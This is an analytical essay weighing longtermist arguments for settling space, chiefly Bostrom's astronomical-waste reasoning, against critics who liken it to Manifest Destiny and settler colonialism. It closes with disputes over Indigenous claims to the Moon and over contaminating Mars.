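# Longtermist Space Settlement Compared with Settler Colonialism and Manifest Destiny

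## What is the longtermist case for settling space, and what is it compared with?

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time; strong versions hold that it is the most important one. Some longtermists argue that if people or their successors lived permanently around other stars and eventually in other galaxies, future good lives could outnumber all lives so far by many orders of magnitude, and that losing this future would be among the worst possible outcomes. Critics such as the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the religion scholar Mary-Jane Rubenstein say these visions repeat stories once used to justify taking land in the Americas.

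The two sides disagree even about vocabulary. Much of the philosophical literature speaks of "colonizing" space. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb uses the word to mean creating self-sustaining colonies beyond Earth, eventually including some outside the solar system. "Space settlement" means the same thing but leaves open whether it resembles empire.

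### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He starts by observing that suns are "heating empty rooms", meaning that their energy disperses and nobody uses it to support lives worth living. This loss is continuous, so he tries to estimate its rate.

Bostrom's cautious estimate counts only flesh-and-blood people. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If an average star could support 10^10 people, somewhat more than live on Earth today, the supercluster could support 10^23 people at any one time. If each lives for about a century, that makes 10^23 lives per century. A century lasts about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay means about thirty trillion (3 × 10^13) fewer lives. He rounds this down to "over ten trillion" and adds that the exact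 number is unimportant so long as it is huge.

A larger estimate includes minds that run on computers. Bostrom uses figures of 10^42 operations per second for a computer powered by one star and 10^17 for a human brain. Each star could then run 10^25 minds, and the supercluster 10^38, which again means 10^38 lives per century. (Dividing by the seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10^28 lives per second; the paper gives 10^29.) This version also assumes that a simulated brain would have experiences like ours, and the biological estimate is included for readers who doubt that.

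He stopped at one supercluster, although it holds only a small part of what a civilisation might reach. He explains in a footnote that the larger the region, the less sure anyone can be that another civilisation will not have got there first.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology, though readers who know only his large numbers often miss this. If each second of delay loses ten trillion lives, speeding up technology would seem to matter more than almost anything else. But an existential risk, meaning human extinction or an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, could prevent space settlement altogether. That would lose far more lives than delay, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause or prevent would last years or decades.

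If the stars remain usable for a billion years and value accrues evenly over that time, a delay of ten million years forfeits one per cent of the total. Cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point gains the same amount. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom can say that a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. The number of people per star cancels out of this calculation, so the enormous population figures affect how settlement compares with other good causes but not the choice between speed and safety.

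He therefore advises putting safety before speed. For utilitarians, he writes, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". His accounting also implies, though he does not dwell on it, that if humanity lived well on Earth until the planet became uninhabitable and never left, it would have lost nearly all its potential value.

### The assumption about happy lives

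All of this assumes that adding a happy life makes the world better, even though nobody would have missed out if that life had never begun. The simplest form of this assumption is the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it. Bostrom argues that one need not be a utilitarian to reach much the same conclusion. People who also value friendship, noble character or beauty will agree with him if they do not count one person's welfare for less because many others are already happy, or because it lies far in the future. The argument still holds if only a significant part of what matters adds up in this way, or if the future is modestly discounted.

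The answer changes on a "person-affecting" view, which rejects the assumption and holds that our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. On this view, a merely possible person who never lives has lost nothing, so extinction is bad because of what it does to the living. In 2003, it would have cut about forty years from each of some six billion lives. Bostrom calls this a large disaster, comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so it is a very important concern but does not dominate the others.

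He adds that if there is even a one per cent chance that medical advances will let some people alive today survive to enjoy the settled universe, those people have a great deal to gain, but only if the technology arrives before they die. A person-affecting utilitarian would therefore have to weigh speed against safety, whereas a total utilitarian would always choose safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies the person-affecting view to artificial intelligence far more capable than humans. He calculates that if such a system could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen the expected lives of people now alive unless the chance of its killing everyone exceeded about 97 per cent.

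Both positions have troubling implications. *Puzzles for everyone*, a reply to the philosopher Kieran Setiya, argues that people who see no positive value in creating happy lives must regard the prospect of a future utopia as no better than that of a barren rock. The total view leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Brad Tabas, in *[To] the last [be] human*, bases a critique of space expansion largely on that conclusion. Tabas goes too far in writing that the number of future people would justify expansion even if every one of them lived the worst life imaginable. The total view subtracts lives that are worse than nothing, so it would count a galaxy full of misery as an enormous loss.

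### From astronomical waste to a case for settlement

Bostrom's title used "astronomical waste" for the loss caused by delaying expansion. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers typically use the phrase for the loss if expansion fails or goes wrong. This change follows Bostrom's own reasoning, since he had concluded that failure would be a much greater loss than delay.

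Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers the total number of possible future lives instead of a rate of loss. The "cosmic endowment" is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. It is finite because the universe is expanding and nothing travels faster than light. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* puts it at about 4 × 10^20 stars. One of the book's calculations supposes that a tenth of the stars have a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each of these planets supports a billion people for a billion years. With Arbital's count of stars and lives of a century each, that comes to about 4 × 10^35 lives.

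The total is far higher for digital minds. *Superintelligence 8*, reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives the endowment as at least 10^85 computational operations, or 10^58 emulated human lives. The second figure follows from the first if emulating a brain takes 10^17 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^26 over a century. Bostrom presents the total as a lower bound, assuming that no other civilisation occupies the observable universe.

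*Eternity in six hours*, a study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers whether anyone could reach those stars. It outlines self-copying probes and examines how fast they might fly, how they would slow down on arrival, and how many spares the senders would need because of collisions with dust. The researchers think a society is unlikely to devote itself to such a project, but they expect a growing civilisation to have resources to spare for it.

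The philosopher William MacAskill brought the idea to general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which contains what he calls a "moral case for space settlement". In an earlier interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that a typical mammal species lasts for hundreds of thousands of years, that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions, and that an interstellar civilisation might survive for hundreds of trillions. In the passage of the book that Tabas quotes, MacAskill counts a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way and twenty billion galaxies that humanity could affect. He argues that *if* the result would be a flourishing society, bringing it about is enormously important. He also holds that a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, so long as its people are well enough off.

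Longtermists' second argument is that settling space would insure humanity against extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Tabas also quotes, reasons that if a catastrophe had to destroy many separate places to end humanity, and if the risks to those places were independent, humanity could have a good chance of surviving indefinitely. The argument depends mainly on that independence, which would not hold for a danger that could spread with people from one world to the next.

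Neither argument implies that space settlement should start now. Seth Baum (2016) accepts that space could hold vastly more good than Earth can, but recommends putting less effort into settlement for now and more into preventing catastrophes that would end civilisation. Billionaires with space companies tend to be more impatient. Elon Musk describes a choice between becoming a multi-planet species and eventual extinction on Earth, and Jeff Bezos looks forward to a trillion people in the solar system, including "a thousand Mozarts". Tabas treats the philosophers and the entrepreneurs as one movement. Their hopes overlap, but the argument in Bostrom's 2003 paper implies that waiting a million years would be better if it made success even slightly more likely.

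### Manifest Destiny

The other half of the comparison begins with Manifest Destiny, the belief in the United States of the 1840s that the country was meant to spread across the continent. The phrase is usually credited to John O'Sullivan, a journalist and supporter of the Democratic Party. In 1839 he had described the nation's birth as "the beginning of a new history", in a text that appears in the American Social History Project's *An American Journalist Explains "Manifest Destiny"*. The famous sentence about Manifest Destiny appeared in the summer of 1845, in an unsigned magazine essay in favour of annexing Texas, which allowed slavery and had broken away from Mexico nine years earlier. Teaching American History's *Annexation* reprints much of the essay with notes. Most scholars credit the essay to O'Sullivan, though some think another writer wrote it.

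In the sentence, O'Sullivan complains about Britain and France, whose diplomats had encouraged Texas to stay independent. He wrote that they were obstructing "our manifest destiny to overspread the continent allotted by Providence", whose purpose was to make room for the country's "yearly multiplying millions". He denied that this was conquest. He expected migrants to expand the country without direction from the government, with California next, as settlers arrived "armed with the plow and the rifle". He thought the labour and danger of winning homes from "the wilderness" would give them a better title to the land than Mexico's. In the passage on California, Mexico is the only rival claimant, and no Native nation is mentioned.

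O'Sullivan's vision was openly racial. He had "Anglo-Saxon" migrants in mind, and he hoped that Black Americans would eventually move south and out of the country. He also predicted that there would be 250 to 300 million Americans by 1945. The actual figure was about 140 million, although he had assumed the country would cover much more territory. Not everyone at the time shared his vision. The former president John Quincy Adams, himself an expansionist, had come to see the annexation of Texas as a plot to extend slavery.

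The country still expanded quickly. It gained more than a million square miles with Texas in 1845 and the lands Mexico ceded after losing a war in 1848, as the Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Manifest Destiny* recounts. Native nations lived on that land, and the government had been driving others westward well before O'Sullivan wrote of manifest destiny. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. Soldiers forced the Cherokee out of the Southeast in 1838, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 of them died in the camps and on the march. In California the Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in the mid-1840s to about 30,000 by 1870, through disease, hunger, forced labour and killings by settlers and state-funded militias. On the Great Plains the army confined nation after nation to reservations. The Dawes Act of 1887 then broke up much of the remaining land into private plots and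 opened the "surplus" to settlers. Native landholdings shrank from about 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934.

### Settler colonialism and terra nullius

Scholars use "settler colonialism" for this pattern, in which newcomers come to stay and found their own society on the land, historically by displacing or destroying the people already there. It differs from colonial rule in which a small number of officials and traders exploit local labour and eventually go home, because settlers want the land itself and the people living on it are an obstacle to getting it.

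The most cited account of settler colonialism is by the historian Patrick Wolfe, who wrote in 2006 that "invasion is a structure not an event". He meant that invasion continues after the first landing and the last battle, through property law, schools and rules about who counts as Native. Wolfe called the drive behind it a "logic of elimination". J. Kēhaulani Kauanui explains in *A Structure, Not an Event* that this means eliminating "the native as native", which includes mass killing, removal from the land and forced assimilation. Under the Dawes Act, for example, a family could survive and still lose the nation to which it belonged. Kauanui also warns that scholars who cite Wolfe without engaging with Indigenous people risk eliminating them a second time, in their scholarship.

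*Terra nullius*, Latin for "land belonging to no one", is a label under which colonisers treated inhabited land as open to taking. The standard example is Australia, which Britain took without a treaty although Aboriginal people lived across the continent. Australia's High Court did not reject the doctrine until 1992. The label fits the United States less well, because its government signed hundreds of treaties acknowledging that Native nations held land, though it then broke many of them. O'Sullivan also treated inhabited land as open to taking when he called it "wilderness".

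The two ideas can also occur separately. Zwiers (2025), in *Plantations in the Peatlands?*, considers settlements in the north-east of the Netherlands, still called "colonies", where nineteenth-century settlers occupied swampland and cleared it for farming. Zwiers finds something of *terra nullius* in how they took up "empty" land, but has more trouble finding Wolfe's structure of invasion. Scholars dispute whether settler colonialism needs a displaced people at all.

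## Do longtermists retell the story of Manifest Destiny?

Nobody has yet settled another world, so the comparison with Manifest Destiny is based first on how people talk about settling space. Rubenstein makes the most detailed version of this comparison in *Astrotopia* (2022). She argues that plans for space continue a long line of stories in which God or history gives a chosen people a new land, and that conquerors used these stories to quiet doubts about taking it.

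### Rubenstein's chain of stories

Rubenstein traces the chain, starting with Canaan, in *Manifest Destiny in Space*, an interview with the magazine editor Nathan J. Robinson. In the Hebrew Bible, God picks Abram, apparently at random, and promises his descendants a land. Canaanites, Amorites, Hittites and others already live there, and God tells the Israelites to kill them and destroy their temples so that the Israelites don't slip into idolatry. Rubenstein adds that this conquest seems never to have happened, and that the Israelites settled much as any other people would. She is concerned with the Christian rulers who later used the story as a blueprint.

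The story continues with Pope Alexander VI, who in 1493 granted Spain the lands Columbus had reached and whatever lay beyond them, except where a Christian ruler already governed. He did not count non-Christians as owners. His stated reason was to spread Christianity, which Rubenstein thinks settled any qualms ordinary people had about displacing, enslaving or killing the inhabitants.

Rubenstein draws her closest parallel with longtermism here, calling the missionary's argument "the Christian version of longtermism". If a soul lives for ever, saving it matters more than anything that happens to the body, so a missionary could believe that saving it justified even enslavement. Both arguments weigh a limited harm now against a good so large that the harm seems negligible. But the missionary claimed to benefit the same person who suffered, while longtermists hope to benefit other people, most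 of whom do not exist yet. The missionary also relied on revelation, whereas anyone can check Bostrom's star counts and dispute his assumptions.

Protestant settlers then described America as the promised land. Rubenstein points to early sermons in which preachers called it God's New Jerusalem and told colonists to eliminate its Native inhabitants, as the Israelites were said to have eliminated the Canaanites. By the 1840s this idea had become Manifest Destiny, and O'Sullivan wrote of a continent "allotted by Providence" without quoting scripture.

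The last link is the American space programme. Wernher von Braun, who built rockets for the Nazis and later for the United States, became a born-again Christian and, according to Rubenstein, insisted that God wanted America to conquer space for Christ. The crew of Apollo 8 read from Genesis as they orbited the Moon. In 2019 Vice President Mike Pence quoted a psalm to assure the National Space Council that God's hand would guide American astronauts.

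Presidents have compared space to the frontier just as openly. In *Space Expansionism*, Collins and Rothe (2026) quote John F. Kennedy in 1962 comparing the old Western frontier with the new frontier of space, and George W. Bush in 2004 likening space exploration to the Lewis and Clark expedition. Donald Trump used O'Sullivan's own phrase in his 2020 State of the Union address, when he spoke of "America's Manifest Destiny in the stars". In his inaugural address of January 2025, he promised to "pursue our manifest destiny into the stars" and to plant the American flag on Mars. Sean Duffy, the acting head of NASA, repeated the phrase that September.

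American politicians plainly do retell the story of Manifest Destiny, but it is much less clear that longtermist philosophers do. Rubenstein's five-point summary of *Astrotopia* names Musk, Bezos, von Braun, Pence and Trump, but no longtermist philosopher. Claire Rostov's review in Reading Religion likewise describes an argument about NASA, Musk and Bezos. Robinson mentions that the book also discusses longtermism, and in their interview Rubenstein calls it "a terrible position" to put a trillion hypothetical beings ahead of the few billion people alive now. But this is an objection to longtermist ethics, and it doesn't depend on the story of Canaan.

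Rubenstein has strong evidence that the space programme inherited the story of Manifest Destiny, since its speakers quote the Bible and explicitly mention the frontier. But Bostrom and MacAskill took their argument from utilitarian philosophy, above all from Derek Parfit's work on future people. Musk connects the space programme with longtermism, since he called MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* "a close match for my philosophy", but his endorsement is not evidence of where MacAskill got his ideas.

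### Torres and the secular religion

Émile P. Torres criticizes the philosophers directly, and writes as a former longtermist. Torres grew up among Christians who expected the rapture any day, and as a child would close the Bible after reading Revelation so that Satan could not look up God's plans. Torres discovered longtermism a few years after losing that faith. In *Longtermism poses a real threat to humanity*, an essay for the New Statesman, Torres writes, "Longtermism was my religion after I gave up Christianity". It met the same needs, except that people would have to build paradise themselves.

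Torres also claims that longtermism implies "a moral duty of sorts to colonise space, plunder the cosmos" and create as many digital people as possible. None of the longtermists quoted in the essay uses the word "plunder". Torres bases the part about creating people on MacAskill's view that a larger civilisation is better if its people flourish. Anyone who accepts the total view has reason to agree, but a longtermist can reject the total view.

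Torres has argued elsewhere that the "potential" longtermists want to protect has three main components: transhumanism (using technology to re-engineer human beings), expansion into space, and an ethics close to total utilitarianism. On this reading, fulfilling humanity's potential means subjugating nature and colonising the universe.

The journalist Tom Midlane made the comparison with Manifest Destiny, though it is easy to credit it to Torres by mistake. Midlane interviewed Torres in 2025 for the magazine *Tribune*, in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*. When Torres described Cosmism, a movement that hopes to re-engineer the whole universe, Midlane said it sounded like Manifest Destiny. Torres answered only that Trump had used the term about space.

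The exchange also suggests that longtermism has a different source, cosmism. Cosmism began in nineteenth-century Russia with Nikolai Fyodorov, an Orthodox Christian who hoped that science would raise the dead and that other planets would give them room to live. Torres thinks longtermists adopted key parts of its modern form. If so, longtermism has a religious source unconnected to the American frontier.

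*Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, by the media scholar Asher Kessler (2024), discusses colonial expansion but never mentions Manifest Destiny. Kessler argues that longtermists treat the future as "an empty and universal space" in which to produce value, and that governments and scientists still take Indigenous land for space exploration. For Kessler, longtermism makes the past almost irrelevant to how people should act, including the thefts that explain why wealth has gathered in places like Oxford and Silicon Valley. O'Sullivan likewise set the past aside when he called his nation's birth "the beginning of a new history".

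Kessler's main argument, however, shows that longtermists differ from believers in Manifest Destiny because they think the great future might never arrive, which is why existential risk matters to them. O'Sullivan thought settlers were destined to fill the continent and expected them to do it without any direction from the government. Most Western thinkers for two centuries believed in progress and expected history to keep improving, whereas longtermists fear that it may end. Toby Ord compares humanity to travellers on a crumbling ledge, who could still fall and lose everything.

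Longtermism better fits Rubenstein's older and broader pattern, in which a prophet warns of disaster and points to a land of safety. Musk warns that an asteroid, a nuclear war or runaway AI will sooner or later destroy humanity on Earth, and he offers Mars as the refuge. O'Sullivan had no such catastrophe in mind. Longtermists therefore sound more like the prophets at the start of Rubenstein's chain than like the newspapermen of the 1840s, although most longtermists would rather prevent the disaster than flee from it.

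### Do longtermists all believe the same story?

Torres usually treats longtermism as part of a larger bundle called TESCREAL, an acronym Torres coined with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres has described the bundle as "a new, secular religion" in which people create heaven themselves.

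The writer Ozy Brennan objects in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that these are separate movements, but concedes that the label has some use. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history. They can have this argument only because they share several unusual assumptions, much as Republicans and Democrats both take voting for granted. But Brennan thinks Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or leave the solar system.

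This is a fair defence of many individuals, but a weaker defence of space settlement, because one of the shared assumptions Brennan lists is that intelligences descended from humanity "can and should spread across the stars". Brennan is more persuasive on the charge of religion. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and doing so is not sinister. Torres also has an ideal society in mind, with lower birth rates, no economic growth and an end to attempts to "subjugate and control" nature. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about which utopia to build.

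Other longtermists answer that their view does not require expansion. They want to prevent extinction and stop any regime or ideology from locking itself in forever, so that later generations can choose for themselves. Ord has proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. Some longtermists would be content if people flourished on Earth for the next billion years.

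Ten billion people at a time, each living for a century, would add up to 10^17 lives over a billion years, roughly a million times the number of people who have ever lived. So there is reason to care a great deal about the future even if people never settle other stars. But longtermists usually quote much larger numbers. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill give a figure of 10^45 people for the Milky Way alone, and Kessler notes that it assumes both space settlement and transhumanism. Longtermism does not entail expansion, but several of its leading philosophers, including MacAskill, favour it, and their most striking estimates depend on it.

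A longtermist can also oppose space settlement, at least for now. *The Case Against The Stars*, a book written during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, accepts Bostrom's premise about the number of future beings and examines what would happen if many of them suffered. Settlers might take factory farming to new planets, or seed them with microbes, starting hundreds of millions of years of predation and disease. A tyranny could entrench itself in a distant colony, and people could create digital minds and mistreat them.

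The book's central argument is that nobody should take an action now if it meets four conditions:

- it is effectively irreversible;
- it carries a real risk of catastrophe;
- nobody can yet reliably prevent that catastrophe;
- waiting would not sacrifice comparable benefits.

The author thinks that launching self-copying probes or founding independent colonies that could expand further meets all four conditions, but exempts activity within the solar system, which may be easier to govern. Longtermists are most likely to dispute the last condition. Bostrom's calculations suggest that very little would be lost by waiting, but those who see colonies as insurance will reply that humanity could die out in the meantime.

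### Who "we" are

Unlike O'Sullivan, who spoke for one nation, longtermists speak for humanity, but Rubenstein distrusts that too. In *Astrotopia* she writes that for men like von Braun and Walt Disney, the Apollo-era phrase "for all mankind" carried "dubious species-level freight", implying that the same creature that started out in caves was about to leap to the stars. In their interview, Robinson brings up a passage of her book about the first Moon landing. Americans had discussed planting a United Nations flag there instead of their own. Rubenstein replies that they planted the American flag but spoke of doing it for all mankind. She thinks billionaires now justify the pursuit of profit in the same way.

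In *We the Living*, the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) attacks this line of criticism. He writes that humanity is one species and that a disaster that ended it would spare no group. He also accuses the critics of a double standard, since Rubenstein herself asks in her preface how "we" might approach outer space. He thinks asking whom a space refuge would save is no more sensible than asking "A lifeboat for whom?" in a shipwreck.

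Ćirković is right that "we" is harmless in a sentence such as "we invented the wheel". But Rubenstein worries about speakers who use the word to credit the whole species with a decision that a few people made, or a benefit that a few will enjoy. Ćirković's lifeboat example supports her case more than his, because the *Titanic* had lifeboat seats for only about half the people on board, and first-class passengers survived at more than twice the rate of third-class passengers.

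Ćirković's main comparison is with the eradication of smallpox. The philosopher James Johnson-Schwartz and colleagues had written that the direct beneficiaries of a settlement would be the settlers and their descendants, since nobody who stayed on Earth would survive a global catastrophe to enjoy the continuation of the species. Ćirković rewrites their passage to be about smallpox. The last American outbreak was in 1949, so someone in Chicago in the 1970s might have said that eradicating the disease in Somalia or West Bengal would benefit only the people there. He writes that readers would find this "immoral and stupid" and should react the same way when critics make the argument about space.

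But people in Chicago did benefit. While the virus survived anywhere, a traveller could bring it back, and health services had to keep watching for it. Once it was gone, everyone was safe from it, including people who had never heard of the campaign. A colony on Mars wouldn't protect people on Earth in this way, because a catastrophe that killed all of them would do so whether or not the colony existed.

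Ćirković anticipates the point about contagion and has two answers. One is that any person may have a small chance of living in a colony, perhaps a better chance than a Chicagoan had of catching smallpox. He gives no figures, and for settlements around other stars the chance for anyone now alive is close to zero. Even a good chance would be a different kind of benefit, because a place on a ship helps only the person who gets it, whereas eradicating smallpox also protected that person's neighbours.

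His better answer is that a disaster might destroy civilisation without killing everyone, and an advanced colony could then help the survivors rebuild. This would benefit people who had stayed behind, provided the colony could support itself without supplies from Earth and chose to help. Mars is close enough for that to be possible. A call for help would take more than four years to reach even the nearest other star, and a ship would take far longer to come.

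He also compares settlement to the Bolshoi Ballet, which enriches many people who will never dance. No doubt many people on Earth would take pleasure in a city on Mars, but the dispute with Johnson-Schwartz was about what happens if the people on Earth are dead.

People who stay on Earth would therefore gain something from settlement, but far less than everyone gained from the end of smallpox. Longtermists can accept this without giving up their argument, because on Bostrom's accounting nearly all the benefit goes to people who would otherwise never exist. But it makes their use of "we" ambiguous, because people alive today would pay for settlement and most of those who would gain from it do not exist yet.

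### What a shared story can prove

Even if Rubenstein is right about every step in her account, the longtermist argument could still be right. It depends on whether adding happy lives makes the world better, whether life in space would be good, and whether anyone today can affect the outcome. A reader can accept all of Bostrom's premises while rejecting all of O'Sullivan's, which were that Providence had set the continent aside for one nation and that settlers earned title to the land by working it.

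The story of the promised land has also inspired people whose cause almost everyone now admires. Enslaved Americans sang about Moses and Pharaoh, and on the night before his murder in 1968, Martin Luther King told a crowd in Memphis that he had seen the promised land. Few people think less of the case for civil rights because the Puritans used the same story to justify conquest.

The resemblance is still a reason for suspicion. The story of Manifest Destiny made it easier to believe that the land was free for the taking and that expansion served a higher purpose, and the people who told it stood to gain if others believed it. When a rocket company's owner says similar things about Mars, listeners have reason to examine each claim more closely. Rubenstein mainly warns about consequences. She thinks the vision can do damage whether or not it ever comes true, because it encourages people to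 give up on the Earth. She could be right even if Bostrom's reasoning had no flaw, because her claim is about how people behave when they believe the story.

The history of Manifest Destiny also suggests first examining any claim that a place is empty. O'Sullivan's readers could have tested his argument most easily by asking who already lived in the "wilderness".

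## Can it be colonialism if nobody lives there?

The most common reply to the comparison is that O'Sullivan's "wilderness" had people in it and Mars does not. Spiked's *Space exploration is not the new colonialism* (2023) puts this most bluntly, pointing out that "nobody lives on the Moon!" and concluding that mining it would exploit no one. Settling Mars would require no Indian Removal Act, because there would be nobody to remove. If the absence of inhabitants is all that matters, people could have the fresh start that earlier settlers wanted without harming an existing population.

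In *A Bright Future for Settler Colonialism*, the historian Clemens Six cites two scholars of space settlement who avoid the word "colonisation". The anthropologist Cameron Smith rejects the association with colonialism because other worlds are "uninhabited by people". The astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra objects that the word implies domination over Indigenous communities, which nobody has found in space.

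The engineer Robert Zubrin, founder of the Mars Society, made a longer case in *Wokeists Assault Space Exploration* (National Review, 2020). He was attacking *Ethical Exploration and the Role of Planetary Protection in Disrupting Colonial Practices* (2020), a white paper by Tavares, Buckner and colleagues for the committee that sets ten-year priorities for American planetary science. Planetary protection rules limit how many microbes spacecraft carry from one world to another. *Ethical Exploration* called for those rules to cover ethics as well as contamination, and warned that calling Mars empty would repeat the idea of *terra nullius*.

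Zubrin answers that colonial crimes were crimes against human beings, committed when the West failed to honour its own principle that everyone has inalienable rights. He accuses the white paper of degrading Indigenous peoples by treating them as part of an ecosystem, which makes killing them a kind of environmental damage and harming microbes just as bad. He writes that the Moon is "a dead rock" that cannot want anything, so giving it rights would only take rights away from people.

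Zubrin overstates the position he is attacking. Tavares and colleagues wrote that microbes deserve moral consideration, but not that a microbe matters as much as a person. They wanted to prevent "capitalist extraction on other worlds", but they did not propose a ban, and their main recommendation was wide consultation on the ethics of future missions. Zubrin's central point still holds. The victims of colonialism were people, so anyone who calls space settlement colonial has to find people in space or show that something else about it is wrong.

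### Means and ends

Six argues that the reply confuses the means of settler colonialism with its end. Settlers wanted "virgin" land where they could build a society they could not have at home. Removing the inhabitants was one way to get that land, so settlers could pursue the same end where there was nobody to remove.

One of his examples is the colony of Georgia, which some writers about Mars cite as a precedent. They describe it as a "social experiment" meant to produce "a perfect society". Its founders hoped to give poor English people a new start and to guard the frontier against Spain. Settlers wrote of its swamps and forests as an untouched paradise, but the Yamacraw already lived beside the bluff where the colonists built Savannah. In little more than a century, Georgia had driven out the Creek and the Cherokee.

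Six thinks space settlement would complete this history, because space is the purest virgin land there could be. Settlers there could escape every existing government, and their descendants might eventually evolve into something other than human. He quotes Haqq-Misra's hope that Mars will become an "autonomous civilisation" rather than an extension of Earth's. Haqq-Misra rejects the word "colonisation", but his hope is very close to what Six thinks settlers always wanted.

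Unlike Six, Patrick Wolfe put elimination at the centre of settler colonialism, though Six concedes that settling land and destroying its people are often intrinsically linked. Scholars may define the term as they find useful, but the important question here is whether the moral condemnation still applies if the definition doesn't require victims.

### Three settlements

North America in 1845 can't be used to answer this question. Americans dreamed of a new society on empty land, and they also took the land from people who lived there. Because the dream and the taking happened together, the example doesn't show which one made the settlement wrong.

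The Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, are a more helpful example because Polynesian peoples settled them twice. The ancestors of the Moriori arrived around 1500, found nobody there, and stayed. Hardly anyone would say they wronged anyone by settling there. In 1835 about 900 Māori, who had lost their own lands in war, landed on the islands. They killed roughly 300 of the 1,700 or so Moriori and enslaved the rest, and by 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. Both groups came looking for somewhere to live, but the second arrival was an atrocity because of what the newcomers did to the people already there.

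Six could object that the first voyagers had no theory about virgin land and no utopia in mind. That may be true, though nobody knows what they hoped for. But conquerors have dispossessed people without believing their land was empty. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztec capital in 1519, it was larger than almost any city in Europe, and he conquered it anyway.

The dream of settling Mars is as ambitious as O'Sullivan's, but as far as anyone knows, Mars has no inhabitants. In this most important respect, it resembles the Chathams in 1500. Six identifies a real continuity in what settlers want, but the word "colonialism" has moral force mostly because of what settlers did to other people. Critics who use the wider definition still have to explain who would be harmed.

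Settling an uninhabited place may still be colonialism, because a colony can be brutal without having any natives. Mauritius was a colony, though it had no people when Dutch sailors landed in 1598. French planters later filled it with enslaved people from Madagascar and East Africa, and after Britain abolished slavery, planters brought in indentured labourers from India.

Settlers on Mars would depend on whoever controlled the air and the flights home. Six notes that some writers, with Australia in mind, ask how voluntary settlement on Mars would be. Tavares and colleagues warn that private companies will put profit before ethics, and cite the East India Company as a precedent. So the "no natives" reply answers the charge of dispossession, but it doesn't show that the settlers would be free.

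### Is the sky empty?

The dream of empty land also made it easier to overlook the people already there. That is a good reason to check whether space is as empty as it looks, and many Indigenous people say it isn't.

The clearest recent dispute was over Astrobotic's Peregrine, a private lander due to carry human remains to the Moon in January 2024 for two companies that sell space memorials. Navajo Nation president Buu Nygren called this "a profound desecration" in the Nation's *Statement on human remains to be sent to moon*. He had asked the American government to delay the launch and consult the tribe. After a probe carried some of the geologist Eugene Shoemaker's remains to the Moon in the late 1990s, NASA had apologised and promised to consult the Navajo before sending any more human remains there.

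This time NASA said it did not control the private cargo, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Biden Administration to Consult with Navajo About Human Remains on the Moon*. The chairman of Celestis, one of the memorial companies, said its service was a celebration, not a desecration. The launch went ahead, but the lander failed and never reached the Moon.

Navajo leaders met NASA's administrator a month later. According to the Navajo Nation's account, *Navajo President Buu Nygren Navajo Council Speaker Crystalyne Curley urge protection from desecration*, Curley explained that the Moon is a deity with a place in Navajo creation stories and ceremonies. NASA said it was willing to review its policies but made no firm commitment before a legal review.

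Zubrin had predicted that sacred claims would work as a veto, and that little would get built in space if any tribe's representative could stop it. The Navajo asked for much less. Nygren said repeatedly that they did not oppose space exploration, and they wanted NASA to keep a promise it had made to them. But he also wrote that the Moon "is not a place for human remains", and people who settle there permanently will eventually die there. A lunar town could respect this by sending its dead back to Earth, but that would be expensive.

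Other Indigenous thinkers go further and describe the sky as full of relations. *An Introduction to Settler Science and the Ethics of Contact* (Shorter and TallBear, 2021) introduces an essay by Suzanne Kite, who draws on Lakota knowledge of the stars for an ethics that includes stars, spirits and extraterrestrials. Kite also interprets Manifest Destiny as a belief in a divine and inevitable movement towards apocalypse. Shorter and TallBear say they fear space programmes that repeat the attitudes of earlier explorers more than they fear unknown extraterrestrials.

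A reader who doesn't believe that the Moon is a deity can still accept part of this. The Navajo are living people with an old relationship to the Moon, and other people can damage that relationship without taking anyone's home. Doing so would be wrong, particularly for a government that has broken so many promises to them, but much less wrong than driving a nation off its land. The claim is strongest for the Moon, which everyone can see and many peoples revere, and weaker for a planet in another galaxy that nobody on Earth has seen.

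Microbes are another possible kind of inhabitant. Tavares and colleagues cite preliminary models in which contamination from a single landing site spreads all over Mars. They argue that any crewed mission would change the planet irreversibly and might harm living things before anyone knew they existed. They also ask what people owe to life that has not evolved yet.

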